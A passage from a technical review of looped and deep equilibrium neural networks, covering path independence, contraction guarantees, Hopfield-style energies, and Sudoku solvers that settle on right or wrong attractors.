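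Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, explains theoretically why input injection matters. Without it, a network that settles can use the input only to select one of the update's existing attracting fixed points. For example, repeatedly applying the map x²(3 − 2x) leads to 0 from a start at 0.4 and to 1 from a start at 0.6. For almost all weight settings, the fixed points are isolated. Near an attracting one, the effect of a small change in the input fades exponentially with the number of steps, leaving little training signal. With input injection, the fixed point can move as the input changes. Labovich's looped transformers without input injection solved no 512-bit strings in any configuration.

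### Recovery from a replaced state

Bansal and colleagues also ran networks for 50 steps on a 13 × 13 maze, then replaced the state with one from a different maze. Networks with both remedies solved the original maze again every time, taking about 29 steps on average, compared with 22 from the normal start. These networks also recovered from added noise and from a state of all zeros.

Networks without input injection never recovered from the swap because, by design, nothing in them still held the original maze. The successful recoveries are the important result because they are the kind of return that Flint's definition requires, and they followed a much larger disturbance than the ones that language models only partly offset.

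### Path independence and how to measure it

Anil and colleagues proposed that such recovery is connected to the benefit of extra steps. Their path independence hypothesis predicts that, among networks that fit the training data, those whose long-run behaviour does not depend on the starting state will gain more accuracy from extra steps. One reason to expect this is that long runs on hard puzzles may pass through states that never occurred in training. These states do not change the final result if all states lead to the same one.

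To measure path independence, Anil and colleagues use the asymptotic alignment score. For two inputs, x₁ and x₂, the procedure is:

1. Run the network on each input from a state of all zeros, and record the final states z₁ and z₂.
2. Swap the final states, so that the run on x₁ starts from z₂ and the run on x₂ starts from z₁. Record the new final states z₁′ and z₂′.
3. Compute the cosine between z₁ and z₁′ and between z₂ and z₂′, and take the average.

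Suppose the state is a pair of numbers and the inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If each step moves the state halfway to the input, every run ends at its own input and the score is 1. If each step instead adds the input to the state, 100 steps from zero lead to (100, 0) and (0, 100). After the swap, both runs end at (100, 100), so the score is 0.71.

The cosine ignores the length of the states, which lets researchers compare networks that work at different scales. The score covers only starting states that come from other puzzles, so a network could score well and still fail from more unusual starting states. Anil and colleagues therefore used an optimizer to search for the starting state, however extreme, that would make the final state differ most from the usual one.

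On 13 × 13 mazes, the path-independent network kept a score of 1.00 and an accuracy of 100% under this attack. The other network's score fell from 0.32 to 0.09, and its accuracy from 87% to 0%. On 64-bit strings, the path-independent network again stayed at 100% accuracy, while the other network's accuracy fell from 67% to 0%.

Both maze networks had tied weights and input injection, but one was trained with 8 steps and the other with 32. The path-dependent network had only 12 steps to recover, the number at which it was most accurate, while the path-independent one had up to 500. Even the halving system, if started at a million, is still at about 245 after 12 steps, so the path-dependent network's fall to 0 may partly reflect its short run. The path-independent network's resistance is more convincing, although this kind of search cannot prove that no harmful start exists.

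### Raising and lowering path independence

Across many networks, higher scores correlated with higher accuracy when the test runs were long enough. Anil and colleagues found the same pattern in classifying blurred digits, inverting matrices and copying labels on a graph. However, a third factor could produce this correlation, such as how well each network had trained.

They therefore retrained 12 parity networks with three separate changes:

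- Half of the training examples started from random noise instead of zeros.
- The number of steps varied at random during training.
- A penalty discouraged the network from reaching similar final states from different starts.

The first two changes raised both the score and the accuracy, and the third lowered both. Some networks trained with random starts and only six steps did badly after six steps. With many more steps, they settled and solved all the 32-bit strings and nearly all the 64-bit ones, even though they had not settled during training.

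These experiments show that changes in training can make path independence and accuracy rise or fall together. They are weaker evidence that path independence itself produces the accuracy, because varying the number of steps also directly trains the network to answer correctly at different depths, and the penalty competes with the main task. Still, three different changes produced the same pattern, which makes coincidence less likely.

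A later intervention supports the same conclusion. In *Think Shallow, Solve Deep*, Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) added a training term that penalizes the size of the last update. This raised a simple looped network's accuracy from 12% to 88% on addition problems with longer carries than it had seen in training. It also eliminated overthinking, which had lowered the network's accuracy by up to 91 percentage points. Removing the term from the training of another network, which finds the nodes reachable from a starting point in a graph, left peak accuracy at 97% but caused accuracy to fall by up to 37 points by step 128.

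### Cycles that give the right answer

A path-independent network does not have to settle on a single point. Anil and colleagues found many mazes on which plain repetition led to a limit cycle while the output stayed correct. When they used a numerical solver called Broyden's method instead, one network ended in different cycles, but its accuracy only fell from 99.98% to 99.97%. The cycles were small, with successive states differing by about 0.5% to 1.5% of their length. This is why the alignment score can be close to 1 even if two runs stop at different points in a cycle.

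Bansal and colleagues had inferred from shrinking updates that their networks converged to fixed points. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024), Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues examined one of these networks between steps 3,001 and 3,400. On mazes from 19 × 19 to 59 × 59, between 88% and 100% of runs alternated between two points. The network still solved every test maze of the usual kind, up to 99 × 99. A path-independent network from Anil and colleagues always reached a fixed point but made errors on mazes larger than 59 × 59.

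Cycles can be harmless because the output layers turn many different states into the same answer. For example, if a state alternates between −1 and 1 and the output depends only on its absolute value, the answer is the same at every step. But a rule that stops the network once its updates become small may never take effect.

Settling provides a guarantee that cycles lack. Viakhirev and colleagues prove that the answer cannot change if the total length of the remaining updates is less than the distance to the nearest state with a different answer. In the halving system at 1.25, the remaining updates add up to 0.25, so an answer that changes only below 0.9 is safe. Repeating the update x + 0.001 also takes small steps, but their total grows without limit. Of the 164 runs in which a network had learned its task, 17 settled, and none of these lost more than 0.4 percentage points with extra steps.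 Most of the others also avoided large losses, but between a fifth and a third lost more than 10 points.

A network can also be designed to converge. Bear, Prügel-Bennett and Hare (2024), in *Rethinking Deep Thinking*, found that networks of the kind Bansal and colleagues used were often unstable in training and that many extrapolated poorly. They made the update a contraction, which required changing the residual connection. If a block B stretches distances by a factor of at most K, the usual update x + B(x) may stretch them by up to 1 + K. Bear and colleagues instead use (1 − γ)x + γB(x), with γ between 0 and 1, which stretches distances by at most 1 − γ + γK, or 0.9 when K = 0.8 and γ = 0.5. They kept this factor close to 1 because a network that converges too quickly may stop changing before information has crossed the puzzle.

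A network is guaranteed to be path independent if its update is a contraction, but its states can settle even if the update is not. Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, found that the states of Sudoku networks settled after the networks reached a solution, even though the update still stretched differences between states in some directions.

### The same answer from every start can be wrong

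Path independence can help a network use extra steps, but it doesn't determine what the network computes. A network that reaches the same wrong answer from every starting point still has a perfect alignment score.

The main tasks also suit the hypothesis because each puzzle has exactly one correct answer. If a puzzle had several, a network could reach different correct answers from different starting points, and its alignment score would be low even though every answer was correct.

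Knutson and colleagues tested the maze networks on two kinds of maze missing from their training data. The training mazes always started at a dead end. When the start could have several open neighbours, accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72% for Bansal and colleagues' network, and to 94% for Anil and colleagues' network. Accuracy fell much more sharply on mazes with loops, which can have more than one route, and extra steps did not help.

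The first network's errors on looped mazes suggest that it had learned something like dead-end filling, a simple method that repeatedly closes off dead ends until none remain. In a maze without loops, this leaves only the correct path, but in a maze with loops it leaves the loops as well. The network's output matched that of dead-end filling on 98.8% of 143,000 mazes, including many that both got wrong. The match is incomplete, since dead-end filling would have solved the mazes whose start was not a dead end.

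The network was trained to mark the shortest path, but this result suggests that finding that path is not its objective. A network that compared routes by length should not leave whole loops in its answer. This one seems to repeat a local rule that produces the shortest path in the mazes it was trained on. Knutson and colleagues found that adding looped mazes to the training data improved overall accuracy but made the networks worse at extrapolating to larger mazes.

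A "harder" problem can have a larger input or require a longer path. Viakhirev and colleagues found that networks trained on small graphs failed on larger ones, but some reached 92% accuracy on same-size graphs that required longer paths. The maze and parity networks can handle larger inputs partly because their convolutional layers apply the same local rule at every position, so their success depends on this design as well as on repetition.

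### What ordinary transformers lack

Ordinary transformers have no repeated update, so the alignment score does not apply to them. They also lack input injection, since the text enters the residual stream only once, before the first layer. If researchers replaced the states at every token instead of just one, the later layers could not recover the original text.

*When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) isolates the effect of weight tying in transformers that apply 12 layers, using between one and 12 different sets of weights. When all models had the same width, separate weights seemed to help slightly, but they also gave the model about ten times as many parameters. When all models had the same number of parameters, the one with 12 separate sets did worst on sequences longer than those in training. On a harder task, every model with three or more sets failed to learn at all, while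 models with tied weights succeeded.

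## Deep equilibrium models, whose output is a fixed point

The maze and parity networks run for a chosen number of steps, and only some of them settle to a fixed point. A deep equilibrium model (DEQ) has no set number of steps because its output is defined as the fixed point. Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019) proposed the design in *Deep Equilibrium Models* after observing that the states of weight-tied language models tended to approach a fixed point as the number of steps grew.

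### Solving for the output

A DEQ consists of one block f with weights θ. For an input x, its output is the state z* that satisfies

z* = f(z*, x).

Equivalently, z* is a root of g(z) = f(z, x) − z, and the size of g(z) is the fixed-point error. One way to try to find the root is to apply f repeatedly. Bai and colleagues instead used Broyden's method, which estimates how g responds to changes in z and moves z to where g should be zero according to that estimate. It starts from z = 0 and stops when the error is small enough or it reaches the step limit.

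For the halving system, g is the straight line (1 − z)/2, so a root-finder that uses its slope reaches 1 in one step. It also takes one step to find the fixed point of the map that takes z to 2z − 1, although repeating that map leads away from the fixed point. A DEQ's output therefore need not be an attractor of the model's update.

On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words, a DEQ built from a transformer block reached a perplexity of 24.2, compared with 24.3 for a 16-layer transformer of similar size. The DEQ needed less memory in training (2.7 GB instead of 8.5 GB), but DEQs took about 2.8 times as long to train as an 18-layer transformer and 1.8 times as long to run. The solver also needed more steps as training went on. Later work tries to make DEQs faster. *Consistency Deep Equilibrium Models* (2026), for example, trains a model to map the solver's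 intermediate states directly to the equilibrium.

*Revisiting Implicit Models* (2023) found that plain weight-tied networks, which repeat the block a set number of times instead of solving for a fixed point, could be both faster and more accurate than DEQs on CIFAR-10.

### A gradient that ignores the path

Training requires knowing how z* changes when the weights change. If we differentiate both sides of z* = f(z*, x) with respect to θ, the weights appear twice on the right, once directly and once through z*:

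dz*/dθ = J · dz*/dθ + ∂f/∂θ.

Here J is the Jacobian of f at z*, the matrix that describes how each number in the new state responds to each number in the old one. Collecting the terms in dz*/dθ and multiplying by the gradient of the loss ℓ gives

dℓ/dθ = (∂ℓ/∂z*) · (I − J)⁻¹ · ∂f/∂θ,

where I is the identity matrix. This technique is called implicit differentiation. In the halving system, written as f(z) = wz + 0.5 with w = 0.5, the fixed point is 1, J is 0.5 and ∂f/∂w is 1, so the formula gives dz*/dw = 2. Raising w to 0.51 does move the fixed point to about 1.02.

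Every quantity on the right is evaluated at z*, so the computer can save memory by not storing the solver's intermediate states. We can expand the inverse as I + J + J² + … if all eigenvalues of J are smaller than 1 in size. The term with Jᵏ is the effect of a weight change that acts k steps before the end. In the halving system these effects are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, adding up to 2. Anything that happened early in a long run has a negligible effect, so runs from 9 and from −7 end up with the same gradient.

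The last three steps alone give 1.75 of the 2, so many researchers differentiate through only the last few steps of a run. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, point out that this also works early in training, when the network may not yet have a stable fixed point. Using the endpoint formula from the start destabilized their training runs.

The path to the fixed point z* can be ignored only once z* is given. If f has several fixed points, the starting state and the solver determine which one the model returns.

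### The contraction theorem and a one-number network

If the update f is a contraction, meaning that it multiplies every distance by at most some r < 1, then it has exactly one fixed point, and repeating it converges to that point from any start. If the first step has length d, the second has length at most rd, the third at most r²d, and so on. The steps after the first t therefore add up to at most rᵗd/(1 − r), which shrinks to zero as t grows, so the states converge to a limit. Because f is continuous, that limit is a fixed point. If there were two fixed points a distance D apart, f would keep them at distance D, but a contraction allows at most rD, so D must be zero.

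By the same reasoning, the distance to the fixed point of a contraction is at most the fixed-point error divided by 1 − r, so in the halving system it is at most twice the error.

The smallest interesting DEQ has a single number as its state:

z = tanh(wz + x).

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 with a slope of at most 1, so the update multiplies the distance between two states by at most |w|. With w = 0.5 the update is a contraction, so every input has exactly one fixed point. For x = 0 the fixed point is 0. For x = 0.5, the state goes from 0 to 0.46, 0.62, 0.67 and 0.68, and converges to about 0.688.

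With w = 2 and x = 0, the solutions are 0 and about ±0.958. At 0, the update has a slope of 2, so iterating from 0.01 gives 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 and eventually 0.958. The slope at the other two solutions is only 0.17, so they attract nearby states.

A DEQ whose solver starts at 0 would stop there immediately, since the error is already zero. The gradient at this middle solution is misleading. It is negative, which means that raising x lowers z*, and with x = 0.1 the middle solution does move to about −0.1. But repeated updates from 0 now climb to 0.97. The middle and lower solutions meet when x reaches about 0.53 and vanish above that value. Where they meet, J equals 1, so the gradient formula divides by zero.

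### Guaranteeing one solution

Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, found a weaker condition than contraction that still guarantees a unique solution. Their network solves

z = σ(Wz + Ux + b),

where W, U and b are weights and σ is a standard activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The condition is that the symmetric part of W, (W + Wᵀ)/2, has no eigenvalue above 1 − m for some m > 0. For a single number, this means w ≤ 1 − m. Since the slope of σ lies between 0 and 1, the difference z − σ(wz + x) then always rises with z, so it can be zero only once. A monotone operator is the counterpart of a rising function in more dimensions.

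The condition rules out w = 2 but allows any negative weight. With w = −2, ReLU and an input of 3, the equation is z = max(0, 3 − 2z). Its only solution is 1, but repeating the update from 0 alternates between 3 and 0 forever. If each step instead moves the state a quarter of the way to the new value, the state goes to 0.75, 0.94 and 0.98. Winston and Kolter prove that this damping converges if the steps are small enough. In practice they used a faster method that converges for any step size but requires inverting a matrix that contains W.

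To keep W within the allowed region during training, they write it as

W = (1 − m)I − AᵀA + B − Bᵀ

and train A and B without restrictions. The term −AᵀA can only lower the eigenvalues of the symmetric part, and B − Bᵀ does not affect them.

The guarantee has several drawbacks. The network can no longer have two stable fixed points for the same input, as the tanh network with w = 2 can. For image networks, the matrix inversion makes each solver step two to three times slower than an ordinary convolution, and the number of steps still rises during training. The best version classified 89% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with about 94% for the ResNet-110 that Jastrzębski and colleagues studied, although the two networks also differ in many other ways.

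It is hard to tell how much the constraint itself reduces accuracy. When Winston and Kolter trained small DEQs of the same structure without it, using Broyden's method, training diverged within a few epochs. Training with the constraint also diverged when they used Broyden's method, so a unique solution helps only if the solver reliably finds it.

Sato and Iiduka (2026), in *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models*, made the whole update a contraction instead. Like Bear and colleagues, they changed the residual connections, but they also had to change the normalization. Dividing features by their standard deviation can stretch small differences several hundredfold when the features barely vary, so Sato and Iiduka only subtracted the mean. Their model ran up to 4.75 times faster on CIFAR-10, with slightly lower accuracy.

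A third approach places the condition mainly on the activation function. In *Subhomogeneous Deep Equilibrium Models*, Sittoni and Tudisco (2024) consider states with positive entries and measure the distance between two states by the largest difference between the logarithms of corresponding entries. Taking square roots halves this distance, so repeated square roots take 16 to 4, 2, 1.41 and on towards 1, even though the square root stretches ordinary distances near zero. A function is subhomogeneous of degree μ if, roughly, multiplying its input by λ > 1 multiplies its output by at most λ to the power μ. The square root has degree 1/2, and Sittoni and Tudisco argue that any degree below 1 guarantees a unique fixed point.

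They conclude that their main layer, z = tanh(Wz) + f(x) + 1.2, needs no restriction on W. This is too strong, as an example with a state of two numbers shows. Let the rows of W be (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and let the input term f(x) be zero. Half the difference between the two numbers, v, must then satisfy v = tanh(2v), the same equation as before, which has three solutions. The layer therefore has three fixed points, one at (1.2, 1.2) and the others at about (2.16, 0.24) and (0.24, 2.16).

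The proof does work if all weights in W are nonnegative, because contributions to the output then cannot cancel. That restriction appears to reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10, two versions with nonnegative weights misclassified 34% and 36% of images, compared with 28% for the two main versions. The nonnegative versions also placed the input inside the activation function, which may explain part of the difference.

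### When a fixed point is also a minimum

A gradient step on a smooth energy E, with step size η, is f(z) = z − η∇E(z). Its Jacobian is I − ηH, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of E. H is symmetric because the order of differentiation does not matter, so the Jacobian is symmetric too. Conversely, if the Jacobian of a smooth update is symmetric everywhere, the update is a gradient step on some energy E. If the Jacobian's eigenvalues at a fixed point are all below 1, the eigenvalues of H there are positive and the fixed point is a local minimum of E.

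With a single number the Jacobian is always symmetric. The energy of the tanh network is

E(z) = z²/2 − ln cosh(wz + x)/w,

whose derivative is z − tanh(wz + x). For w = 2 and x = 0, E is 0 at the middle fixed point and about −0.16 at the outer two. The landscape has two valleys with a hill between them, and a solver that stops at 0 has found the top of the hill.

A network whose state is two numbers can converge even if its steps don't follow the downhill direction of any energy. Consider the update that takes (a, b) to (−b/2, a/2), which rotates the state by a quarter turn and halves its length. Starting from (8, 0), it goes to (0, 4), (−2, 0), (0, −1) and on towards the origin. The update is a contraction with factor 1/2, but its Jacobian is not symmetric, because one off-diagonal entry is −1/2 and the other is 1/2. If each step followed the downhill direction of an energy, that energy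 would have to fall all the way round a circle and yet return to its starting value, which is impossible.

The distance from the origin falls at every step, but this happens with every contraction, so it is not evidence that the update depends on an objective.

In Winston and Kolter's formula, the term B − Bᵀ supplies the rotation. Without it W is symmetric, and the solution of a ReLU network minimizes

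½ zᵀ(I − W)z − (Ux + b)ᵀz

over all states without negative entries. For the example with w = −2 this is 1.5z² − 3z, which is indeed lowest at 1. The damped update is a gradient step on this function followed by replacing negative numbers with zero. Because of that second operation its Jacobian need not be symmetric, so the symmetry test applies only to plain, smooth gradient steps.

Researchers can also design a network around an energy from the start. In *Equilibrium Propagation* (2016), a forerunner of DEQs, the prediction is a local minimum of an energy that depends on the input. *Optimization Induced Equilibrium Networks* (2021) constructs layers whose fixed point minimizes an explicit convex function. *Improving equilibrium propagation without weight symmetry through Jacobian homeostasis* (2023) trains networks toward symmetry by penalizing the asymmetry of the Jacobian. None of these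 energies is the loss on a test example, so a network can minimize its energy exactly and still give the wrong answer.

### Attention as a step down an energy

A Hopfield network stores patterns as low points of an energy function and retrieves one from a partial or noisy cue. *Modern Hopfield Networks with Continuous-Time Memories* (2025) summarizes the classical version, in which each entry of the state vector q is 1 or −1. The energy is −½qᵀWq, where W is computed from the stored patterns, and the update replaces q with the signs of Wq.

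Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, extended this to continuous states. For stored patterns x₁ to x_N and a state ξ, their energy is, up to a constant,

E(ξ) = ½ ξ·ξ − (1/β) ln Σᵢ exp(β xᵢ·ξ).

The first term favours short states and the second favours states that resemble a stored pattern, with β controlling how sharply it separates them. The gradient is ξ − Σᵢ pᵢxᵢ, where the weights pᵢ are the softmax of the similarities β xᵢ·ξ. A gradient step of size 1 removes the old ξ completely and leaves

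ξ_new = Σᵢ pᵢxᵢ.

This is the core operation of attention. The state acts as the query, the stored patterns as the keys, and the result is an average weighted by similarity.

If the two stored patterns are the numbers 1 and −1, the update becomes ξ_new = tanh(βξ), the one-number DEQ with w = β and no input. At β = 2 it retrieves a value near 1 or −1, depending on the sign of the cue. At β = 0.5 every cue leads to 0, the average of the two patterns. Replacing the stored patterns moves the minima, and the same update then leads to the new minima. This system therefore does depend on its objective in a way an experimenter can test.

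Ramsauer and colleagues prove that repeated updates bring the energy towards its value at a stationary point. That point can be a saddle instead of a minimum, and in the example, updates that start at exactly 0 stay on the hill. They also prove that a single update nearly completes retrieval if the patterns are well separated. This matters because a transformer applies each attention layer only once.

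According to *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024), the Hopfield update matches attention exactly for a single head whose projection matrices are identities. Real transformers differ in ways that affect convergence. The convergence theorem assumes fixed stored patterns, but in self-attention the keys come from tokens whose states are also changing. A residual layer adds the retrieved vector to the state instead of replacing it, and the next layer has different weights and so a different energy. One attention operation can therefore be a descent step even if the whole stack doesn't descend any single energy. The Energy Transformer avoids this problem because its block is designed as gradient descent on a single energy, as *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) describes.

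### Language models trained as fixed-point solvers

*Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) extends the equilibrium approach to larger language models. In its Attractor Models, an ordinary transformer, called the backbone, proposes an output state y₀, and a smaller block refines it by solving y* = f(y*, y₀). The solver combines several recent states to speed up convergence and stops when the relative error is small enough. One can convert both y₀ and y* into token predictions and compare them to measure what the refinement adds.

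They compared these models with ordinary transformers and with Parcae, a language model that loops its middle layers about eight times. The table gives perplexity on held-out text, where lower is better.

| Parameters | Transformer | Parcae | Attractor Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 million | 21.48 | 19.06 | 18.30 |
| 370 million | 15.79 | 14.49 | 14.03 |
| 770 million | 13.08 | 12.49 | 12.09 |

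Attractor Models also used 25% to 31% less computation in training than Parcae. The largest Attractor Model was better at predicting the last words of passages than a larger transformer, which had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on twice as much text. The Attractor Model also scored higher on one set of benchmarks. The transformer did slightly better on held-out perplexity, at 11.95, and on an extended set of benchmarks.

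Part of the advantage may come from greater depth or width rather than from fixed points. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad matched the models by parameter count, but in their listed settings, the largest Attractor Model has 37 layers and the corresponding transformer has 18 layers of the same width. The smaller Attractor Models were deeper and wider than their counterparts.

Experiments with smaller models of 60 million parameters isolate the design choices better. A standard DEQ that started from zero had a perplexity of 42.2 and needed 14.6 solver steps on average, while an Attractor Model had a perplexity of 34.1 and needed 8.4 steps. Feeding y₀ into every step was essential. When y₀ only set the starting state, 12% of tokens converged within the step limit, compared with 99.7% when it was fed into every step.

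The paper also describes looped models as truncated fixed-point solvers. If the looped block is a contraction with factor L in a region that contains the starting state y₀, then the state after T loops satisfies

‖y_T − y*‖ ≤ Lᵀ ‖y₀ − y*‖,

where Lᵀ is L to the power T. With L = 0.5, eight loops leave at most 0.4% of the original distance, but with L = 0.9 they may leave 43%. The bound follows directly from the contraction theorem and depends on its assumption, which, as Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad acknowledge, a trained transformer block need not satisfy. It compares two ways of running the same block, so it does not show that a separately trained looped model has a fixed point to approach.

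They further argue that equilibrium training keeps the block stable, because the factor (I − J)⁻¹ in the gradient grows without limit as an eigenvalue of J approaches 1, which should push training away from that boundary. However, they trained the two smaller models with a gradient that takes less compute because it replaces this factor with the identity matrix, which removes the effect. Even with the full gradient, a fixed point can also lose stability when an eigenvalue passes −1, where the factor is only 1/2. This often produces a two-step cycle.

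After training, the solver was almost unnecessary. All three models performed best after one refinement step, but the backbone's proposal was nearly as good with none. At 140 million parameters, the proposal alone matched or beat Parcae with eight loops. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad call this equilibrium internalization, meaning that the backbone learns during training to place its proposal close to the fixed point. The trained model therefore gets nearly all its performance from one pass through layers with separate weights. Testing whether training with the solver improved that pass would require training the same backbone without the solver.

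## Sudoku solvers that converge to right and wrong answers

A weight-tied network can have several fixed points for one input, and the one it reaches may not be the right answer. In 2025 and 2026, researchers studied this problem in small networks that solve difficult Sudoku puzzles. Their main benchmark, Sudoku-Extreme, has 1,000 training puzzles. A conventional solver has to guess and backtrack an average of 22 times per puzzle. Each puzzle has one solution, and an answer counts as correct only if every cell is right.

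### Two small recursive models

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced this benchmark and HRM, a network with 27 million parameters. HRM keeps two states: a low-level module updates one several times, then a high-level module updates the other once. A few of these cycles make up a segment, and HRM runs up to 16 segments, each starting from the states the previous one ended with. The output layer reads only the high-level state. Training computes a loss and updates the weights after every segment, a method called deep supervision. HRM solved 55% of the test puzzles.

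In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) replaced both modules with a single two-layer network, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). One state holds the current answer and the other serves as scratch space. With 5 million parameters, TRM solved 87.4% of the puzzles.

Wang and colleagues attribute HRM's success to its two speeds. A recurrent network that settles early wastes its remaining steps, but in HRM each high-level update gives the low-level module a new fixed point to approach. Later experiments cast doubt on this explanation. Jolicoeur-Martineau cites an analysis by the ARC Prize Foundation in which deep supervision raised accuracy on the foundation's visual puzzle benchmark from 19% to 39%, while the two-speed design added only about 3 percentage points. Rodrigues and Kang (2026) report in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* that a recurrent transformer with one state slightly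 outperformed HRM on Sudoku.

TRM's accuracy still fell to 71.9% without the second state. In *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026) suggest that this state works as a shortcut that carries information past later updates. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes a model that replaces the second state with such a shortcut.

It was also unclear whether these models reach fixed points. HRM's training replaces the factor (I − J)⁻¹ in the equilibrium gradient with the identity matrix, a shortcut that assumes the states have converged. Jolicoeur-Martineau objects that HRM assumes this after only four updates, although Wang and colleagues' plots show the states still changing after many more. Dropping the shortcut and computing the gradient through a full cycle of seven updates raised TRM's accuracy from 56.5% to 87.4%. Replacing the repeated updates with a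 fixed-point solver made TRM slower to train and less accurate.

In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) tested whether HRM keeps the correct answer after solving a puzzle. It did on hard puzzles, but on puzzles with only one row or one cell missing, it kept the correct answer only about 75% of the time. Sometimes it never found the missing digit even when there was only one. Adding partly solved puzzles to the training data removed this failure and raised accuracy on the hard puzzles to 59.9%.

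### Wrong answers that attract

HRM's average loss over the test set falls smoothly from segment to segment. Ren and Liu found that the loss on an individual hard puzzle often drops quickly at first, stays level for many segments, and then either falls suddenly to zero or never reaches it. If a tenth of the puzzles were solved at each of ten steps, the average loss would fall steadily even though no single puzzle improved gradually. Much of the evidence for refinement in other networks also consists of averages, which could hide the same pattern.

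While the loss is flat, the state often stays near a point that gives a wrong answer. Ren and Liu mapped one puzzle that had one attractor at the right answer and another at a wrong answer. States that started closer to the right one reached it within one or two segments, but those that started closer to the wrong one stayed there for many segments or permanently.

Ren and Liu then counted the rule violations in the decoded grids, where a row with three 5s counts as two violations. The wrong attractor appeared to be a shallow local minimum of this count, which rose slightly on the way to the right attractor before falling to zero. Optimizers get stuck in such minima, but Ren and Liu say it would be premature to conclude that HRM minimizes the count. They measured it on a two-dimensional slice of the state space and did not intervene on anything in HRM that might represent it. The count also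 ignores the given digits, which HRM can overwrite, so a grid with no violations could still be wrong.

Ren and Liu conclude that HRM guesses rather than reasons. They relabelled the digits of each puzzle to create nine equivalent versions and took a majority vote, which raised accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%. Adding the partly solved training puzzles and votes across several saved versions of the network raised it to 96.9%.

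Rodrigues and Kang instead describe HRM as refining a solution. Setting the high-level state to zero lowered the share of correct cells by 6.8 percentage points at the first segment and by 26 at the last. Keeping that state fixed after the first segment lowered the share by 9.1 points. But these are averages too, and they would look similar if HRM solved each puzzle suddenly, at a segment that varied between puzzles.

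### Equilibrium Reasoners

Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026), in *Equilibrium Reasoners*, tried to train a network whose attractors are right answers. Their model, EqR, has the same layers as TRM but updates each state by

z(k+1) = z(k) + (1 − λ)(f(z(k), x) − z(k)) + βε(k),

where ε(k) is random noise, λ is 0.05 and β is 0.01. Without the noise, each step covers 95% of the distance to the network's output, so the halving system would go from 9 to 5.2 instead of 5. The noise is meant to keep the state from settling too early at a wrong answer. EqR also starts each run from a random state, so that training covers more of the state space.

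One iteration applies two layers 21 times each, for 42 layer applications. Training uses at most 16 iterations per puzzle. At test time, Huang and colleagues can run more iterations, or restart from several random states and keep the answer from the run with the lowest fixed-point error over its last three iterations. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

| Model and test procedure | Sudoku-Extreme | Mazes |
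|---|---|---|
| TRM, 16 iterations | 84.8 | 44.9 |
| EqR, 16 iterations | 86.4 | 82.2 |
| EqR, 64 iterations | 93.0 | 88.9 |
| EqR, 64 iterations from each of 128 starts | 99.8 | 93.0 |

The 99.8% result takes 8,192 iterations per puzzle. A single run of 1,024 iterations, or about 43,000 layer applications, solved 96.1% of a random subset of 2,048 puzzles. A learned stopping rule reduced the average to 59 iterations, with 95.3% accuracy.

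Each maze measures 30 × 30 and has exactly one shortest path. An earlier benchmark included many mazes with several shortest paths but counted only one of them as correct, and extra iterations did not help there. Huang and colleagues also used a smaller network for mazes, because larger networks solved nearly all the mazes. Random starts alone raised accuracy at 16 iterations from 44.9% to 68.6%, and adding noise raised it further to 82.2%. Random starts also made the networks more path independent.

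### Comparison with feedforward networks

Feedforward networks with 4, 16 and 64 layers solved 1.8%, 2.1% and 2.6% of the Sudoku puzzles and none of the mazes. Weight tying alone does not explain the gap between these results and 99.8%, since EqR's best result takes over 5,000 times as many layer applications as the 64-layer network. Huang and colleagues therefore also compared networks that all apply 42 layers but differ in how many of those layers are distinct:

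| Distinct layers | Repetitions | Sudoku puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 1 | 2.6% |
| 21 | 2 | 3.3% |
| 6 | 7 | 4.8% |
| 2 | 21 | 32.6% |

The network with 42 distinct layers solved about 94% of its training puzzles, so it had the capacity to fit them but did not generalize. Repetition may not be the only reason the last network did better. It has 5 million parameters instead of 106 million, which leaves less room for memorizing 1,000 puzzles. The amount of data also matters. When Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 3.8 million puzzles, it solved 16.9%.

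With 16 times as many repetitions and a weight update after each iteration, the two-layer network solved 74.7% of the puzzles. Spreading the losses over the same long run but updating the weights only at the end gave 47.1%. The network's success therefore depends heavily on how it is trained, as well as on weight tying.

### Four landscapes

To see where runs end up, Huang and colleagues ran 256 Sudoku puzzles from 512 random starts. They distinguish four cases, which respond differently to extra computation:

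| Attractors for the puzzle | More iterations | More restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Only wrong ones | No help | No help |
| Right and wrong ones | Help only in the right basin | Help most |
| A right one with a small or weak basin | Can help once the state is in the basin | Help |
| A right one with a large basin | Help most | Help a little |

In the first two cases, a low fixed-point error can accompany a wrong answer. For example, the one-number network z = tanh(2z) from the previous section has a positive and a negative attractor. If the positive one is right, running more steps from −0.01 only moves the state closer to the wrong answer, while the fixed-point error approaches zero.

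Restarts help only if you can choose among the results. Suppose 30% of starts lead to the right answer and the rest to the same wrong one. Ten restarts would reach the right answer at least once 97% of the time, but a majority vote would usually pick the wrong one. Choosing the run with the lowest fixed-point error works if runs that end at the right answer converge better. In plain TRM, low error was an unreliable sign of a right answer, and voting could do better. After training with random starts and noise, choosing by fixed-point error matched or beat voting.

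### States that do not settle

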